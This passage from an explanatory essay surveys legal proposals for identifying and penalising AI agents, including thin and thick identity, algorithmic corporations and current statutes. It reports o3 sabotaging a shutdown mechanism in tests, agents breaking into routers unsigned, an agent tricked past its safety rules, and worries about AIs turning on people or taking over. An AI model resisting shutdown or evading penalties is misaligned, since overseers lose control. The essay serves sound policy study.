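Linked identifiers of the kind Chan and colleagues propose could show the FBI which run started which, but not who ought to be penalized or whether penalizing any of these AIs would do any good.

### Finding the person behind an agent

Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the link between an AI's action and a human principal, such as the user or the developer. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A regulator that licensed medical agents, for example, would need this link to find the company behind an unlicensed one.

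Suppose a stranger tricks one GPT-7 agent into ignoring its safety rules. That agent starts fifteen small Qwen agents, which lure the household's innocent Claude into the contractor's network. An investigator has to distinguish the Claude from the Qwen agents, or the householder may take the blame for the stranger's crime. But the investigator doesn't have to decide whether the Qwen agents are one agent or fifteen, because they all lead back to the stranger, and thin identity requires only a reliable trail to the person responsible.

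Tracing an AI agent to the person liable for it may be hard, because anyone who might be liable has a reason to hide the connection. People already use shell companies and stolen identities to do this, and starting another copy of a model costs far less than either.

### Why a penalty has to reach the goal

"Thick identity" means sorting AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise each unit directly. Arbel and colleagues argue for it by analogy with employees. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, whether or not it also holds Walmart liable. Walmart can't watch every employee all the time, but the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it.

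An AI agent also makes many decisions that nobody reviews. Its goals come from its training, its system prompt, the user's request and its surroundings, and they may not match what any person wanted. If a penalty would set those goals back, a competent agent has a reason to avoid it. This is true even if the agent isn't conscious and fears nothing, as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal and the penalty falls on whatever has that goal.

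The paper illustrates this last condition with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. Suppose Betty can make £1,000 from a fraud that carries a £5,000 fine. Anna would pay the fine, so if Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, even a larger fine wouldn't deter her.

Now suppose the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants. Anna will willingly confess to Betty's frauds, and may give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

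| The twins' goals | Punish only Anna | Punish only Betty | Punish both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Betty carries on | Betty stops | Betty stops, but Anna suffers for nothing |
| Shared | Both carry on | Both carry on | Both stop |

The right-hand column is a problem for the claim that a penalty works only if the law counts correctly. Punishing both twins stops the fraud in either case, although it is unfair to Anna in the first. Courts sometimes accept that unfairness. The paper mentions a Brazilian court that ordered two identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it. Punishing a whole group of AI agents would also hurt the people whose harmless agents lost their money or computing time.

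Some evidence suggests that models respond differently depending on what is under threat. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy.

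The same uncertainty affects promises. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models, partly to make them less likely to resist shutdown. As the paper points out, this can work only if a model's goals concern its weights. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that whether they do depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Six obstacles to finding the unit

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why it is hard to sort AIs by their goals.

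| Difficulty | Example | How a penalty could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms | Seventeen copies of Claude work on one network | They may share one goal or have several |
| Coordination across models | Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and Alexa work together | Dividing them by vendor may split a group with one goal |
| Gradual replacement | An agent gets new weights, then a new prompt, then a new context | The penalty may reach a successor with other goals |
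| Rapid creation and destruction | The Qwen agents have gone before the FBI arrives | Nothing is left to penalise |
| Copying | A developer copies the weights alone, or the prompt and conversation too | Each copy may inherit only some of the original's goals |
| Limited observability | Two agents behave alike for different reasons | Investigators have to infer goals from behaviour |

These problems are all worse because investigators cannot observe an agent's goals directly. If they could, they could easily group the seventeen Claudes by goal, whatever their origin. At present nobody can reliably read goals from a model's weights, and an agent that expects a penalty may also behave misleadingly.

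Some proposals for legal personhood assume that AI systems have already been told apart. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, consider creating fictional legal persons, like corporations, for AI systems that are suitably advanced and "individuated". For the household's swarm, someone would first have to decide which parts count as a single system.

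### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose letting the AIs do the sorting. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners must disclose who they are and publicly record any change of ownership.

When the company forms, an AI manager receives a private key, a secret number it can use to sign the company's actions. Anyone can check the signature against a public registry. The manager can also issue tokens that carry narrower powers. In the household, one Claude might let its first copy inspect the network settings, its twelfth spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents only look at nearby routers. A shop that receives a token checks that it is valid and covers the purchase, but doesn't need to know whether two tokens belong to the same agent. An investigator can trace a token to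 the key, and the key to the company's owners, which provides thin identity.

The law would treat every signed action as the company's own. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not use this defence for a subagent, because the law would recognise no agent below the company. If build C ran inside an A-corp, its main loop and three subagents would be one legal actor, and so would a swarm of a hundred agents.

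The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. A court could go after their other assets if they had left the company with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues are willing to give up this limited liability if it works badly. They point out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software.

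Thick identity is supposed to follow from the manager's need for money and computing time. Whatever its goal, it needs these resources, so it has a reason to be careful about who else can spend them. Suppose a helper would bring a gain of G if it shared the manager's goals and a loss of L if it didn't. If p is the probability that it does, sharing control is worthwhile only if:

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + G)

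Suppose the company has £10,000, and a helper with full control would either earn it another £2,000 or spend everything on a project of its own. The manager should then share the key only if it is more than 83% sure of the helper's goals. If a limited token puts only £100 at risk for a possible gain of £200, the manager needs to be just over 33% sure.

In the paper's example, one Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second only research car services to the airport. When a manager misjudges a helper and shares too much, each will race to spend the money before the other can. The company then runs out of computing time and stops. Arbel and colleagues predict that the surviving companies will be those whose controllers share a coherent set of goals.

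This would let the twins sort themselves by their goals. If they had separate goals, neither would give the other her key. If they shared a goal, they could safely run one company, and a fine on it would hurt them both. Fining an A-corp is therefore collective punishment of a group whose controllers have chosen one another.

### Would the sorting work?

The prediction assumes that a harmful act will cost the company money. But according to the paper, the company has legally done nothing without a certificate, and a router that accepts a default password doesn't require one. An AI manager trying to protect its company's assets could therefore sign contracts with the certificate and break into routers without using it.

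Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. It would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who had no chance to check a certificate, and it would not work when both sides of a deal prefer secrecy. They therefore want the law eventually to require AIs that act in public to be registered, and businesses to verify the registration. Those duties would make an anonymous break-in an offence in itself, but investigators would still have to find out whose agents did it.

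A penalty also can't exceed what the company has. Suppose a company with £500 could make £5,000 for its owners from a scheme that has an even chance of discovery. On average it would lose £250 in assets, which is a poor deterrent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, raises a related objection to AI personhood in general: a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail. The paper's remedies are registration costs, capital requirements and the power to reach the owners' own money. These may well work, but largely by putting pressure on humans.

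A company's survival in a market is weak evidence that it has a coherent goal. Human companies can last for decades with quarrelling departments if they pay their bills. An A-corp could also prosper by causing harm that nobody detects. A manager can profitably give narrow tokens to AIs with different goals, so a successful company might contain many agents in the thick sense. At most, competition would make the few AIs with broad powers agree with one another.

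Human ownership creates another difficulty. Arbel and colleagues concede in a note that if the AI's goals diverge from the owner's, the owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that an owner might instead let a profitable AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI without such an arrangement has less to lose from a fine, because the money would not have served its own goals anyway.

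*The Static Agent Assumption* criticizes the proposal directly for treating agents as more stable than they are. An upgrade could give the AI managing a company new goals while the company kept its name, money and debts. Human companies change managers too, and the threat of a fine still influences whoever is in charge, so this objection is less damaging than it sounds. But the threat works only if the manager cares about it. An AI that will be replaced at the end of the month, and whose goal is to finish one job by then, has little reason to worry about a fine next year.

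Shared goals don't guarantee careful work, either. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, the coders shared a model and a client, but none of them was responsible for the whole program. A fine would give an A-corp's manager a reason to make someone responsible for the whole job, if the manager understood the cause.

Nobody has tested whether AIs would sort themselves this way. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation supports their claim that AIs respond to incentives, but the prediction about companies rests mainly on economic reasoning and the history of human firms.

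One worry about A-corps is that an AI might behave well for years and then turn on people once it had enough money. Arbel and colleagues reply that the state could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, that lawful wealth would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a system they profit from. The first part of this reply assumes that the state could still enforce a confiscation order, which people who fear such a turn doubt. Another worry is that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

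### The case for looking only for people

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin hold that AI programs are not responsible actors. They hold that the legal question is which of the people and companies using these programs should answer for the results.

They set out to solve the problem of intention. Much of the law depends on what someone meant to do. The American statute on computer intrusion, for instance, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In the household example, perhaps nobody intended any unauthorised access. If AI has no intentions, people could escape liability by delegating tasks to it.

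Ayres and Balkin propose that the law should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose judging the people who design, maintain and use the program by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of their state of mind. Replacing an employee with software should not reduce the care a company owes its customers. By this standard, the householder, who only tapped "Yes" to a faster connection, would probably have a good defence, but a company whose network service foreseeably broke into routers would not.

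Under this approach, if a company emailed customers' names to its managers by mistake, a court would ask whether the company had trained or configured the system carelessly, or failed to supervise it. These questions would be much the same for build A and build C, and the number of subagents would matter little. With build E, the court would also have to consider the three vendors. Ayres and Balkin suggest treating the firms that train, adapt and host a model somewhat like the firms that contribute to a finished product, each with duties that fit its role.

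They briefly consider a case that resembles a subagent, in which an AI publishes a defamatory statement after prompting another AI. They would apply the law of defective products. By extension, if a main loop gave its subagent bad instructions, that would be evidence of a badly designed product, and the court wouldn't have to treat the main loop as a negligent manager.

Maarten Herbosch's 2025 article *Liability for AI Agents* also looks to human principals. As quoted by Arbel and colleagues, he argues that the case for making agents "e-persons" is weaker because they are so limited and need to consult people so often. Arbel and colleagues called this dated in early 2026, when agents could complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. They cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about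 every seven months, and more recently about every four. Herbosch's argument is therefore much weaker now, but Ayres and Balkin's doesn't depend on close supervision.

More recently, Gervais and Nay (2026) defend the same general position in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that the law can attribute an AI's conduct to someone without making the AI a legal person. They propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional. The law firm Jones Walker lists developers, deployers, integrators and users among those who could be held responsible.

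Another argument against A-corps is historical. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners but no human managers. The owners could pay damages but might not know what had happened.

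Arbel and colleagues' strongest reply is that human principals may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and that even a careful one can't foresee everything an agent will do. But an A-corp's owner could be abroad too, and compulsory insurance could cover a principal who has no money. Liability can still be useful when a principal can't foresee an accident, because a company that has to pay for such accidents has a reason to buy better monitoring or use fewer agents.

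The comparison with Walmart also leaves out how much more control a company has over an AI agent than over an employee. Walmart can't rewrite an employee's character, but the company that runs the sales agent can rewrite its prompt, remove its email tool or shut it down. Holding the principal liable should therefore prevent more harm with AI agents than with staff. Thick identity adds the most when an agent runs for a long time on its own money and the people behind it can no longer change it or shut it down.

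### What current laws name

For now, laws written for advanced AI mainly place duties on companies and define those duties in terms of models or systems. California's SB 53, which doesn't define "agent", applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above a set threshold, must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user.

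If a frontier model starts seventeen copies of itself, there is still one model and one developer under the law. If it starts subagents that run on another company's frontier model, there are two developers, each with duties for its own model. A small open model may fall below the computing threshold, and then its developer has no duties under this law, even if that model did the damage. A company that only builds a harness around someone else's model isn't a frontier developer.

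Arbel and colleagues complain that SB 53 doesn't explain how to attribute an evasion of control when a model has millions of instances. This hardly matters for the developer's reporting duties, because all the instances trace back to the same company. The number of incidents can matter, though, because the law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident causes more than $1 billion in property losses. If seventeen copies each cause $100 million of damage, someone has to decide whether that is one incident, which would pass the threshold, or seventeen, which would not.

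New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts its duties on large developers of frontier models, so starting a subagent doesn't create a new party with duties there either.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and "AI systems", and has no separate definition of an agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who put models or systems on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work.

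Build C could be one AI system under that definition, with the sales company as its provider. But a querying subagent also takes input, infers and produces output, so it could meet the definition too, much as a part can meet the ISO definition of an agent. In practice, the answer probably depends on how the company supplies the software. A subagent that runs only inside the sales system looks like a component, but it would look like a separate system if the company sold it on its own.

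Singapore's government published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four aims as limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they get from other companies. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility by having its agent delegate work to a subagent.

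Argentina may go further by creating a new category of company for businesses that AI operates. President Javier Milei submitted the bill in May 2026 (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026), and the Senate resumed its committee debate in August after a delay (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). The company would be the legal unit, however many agents it used.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would open financial, economic and political systems to AI. Arbel and colleagues reply, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), that agents are entering these systems anyway, and that registration would at least give them names and seizable assets. Argentina's bill would require an automated company to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm that its agents cause. But Arbel and colleagues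 think the bill leaves out the essential part, because without a registry of keys or disclosure of the owners, a victim might never find out which company's agents caused the harm.
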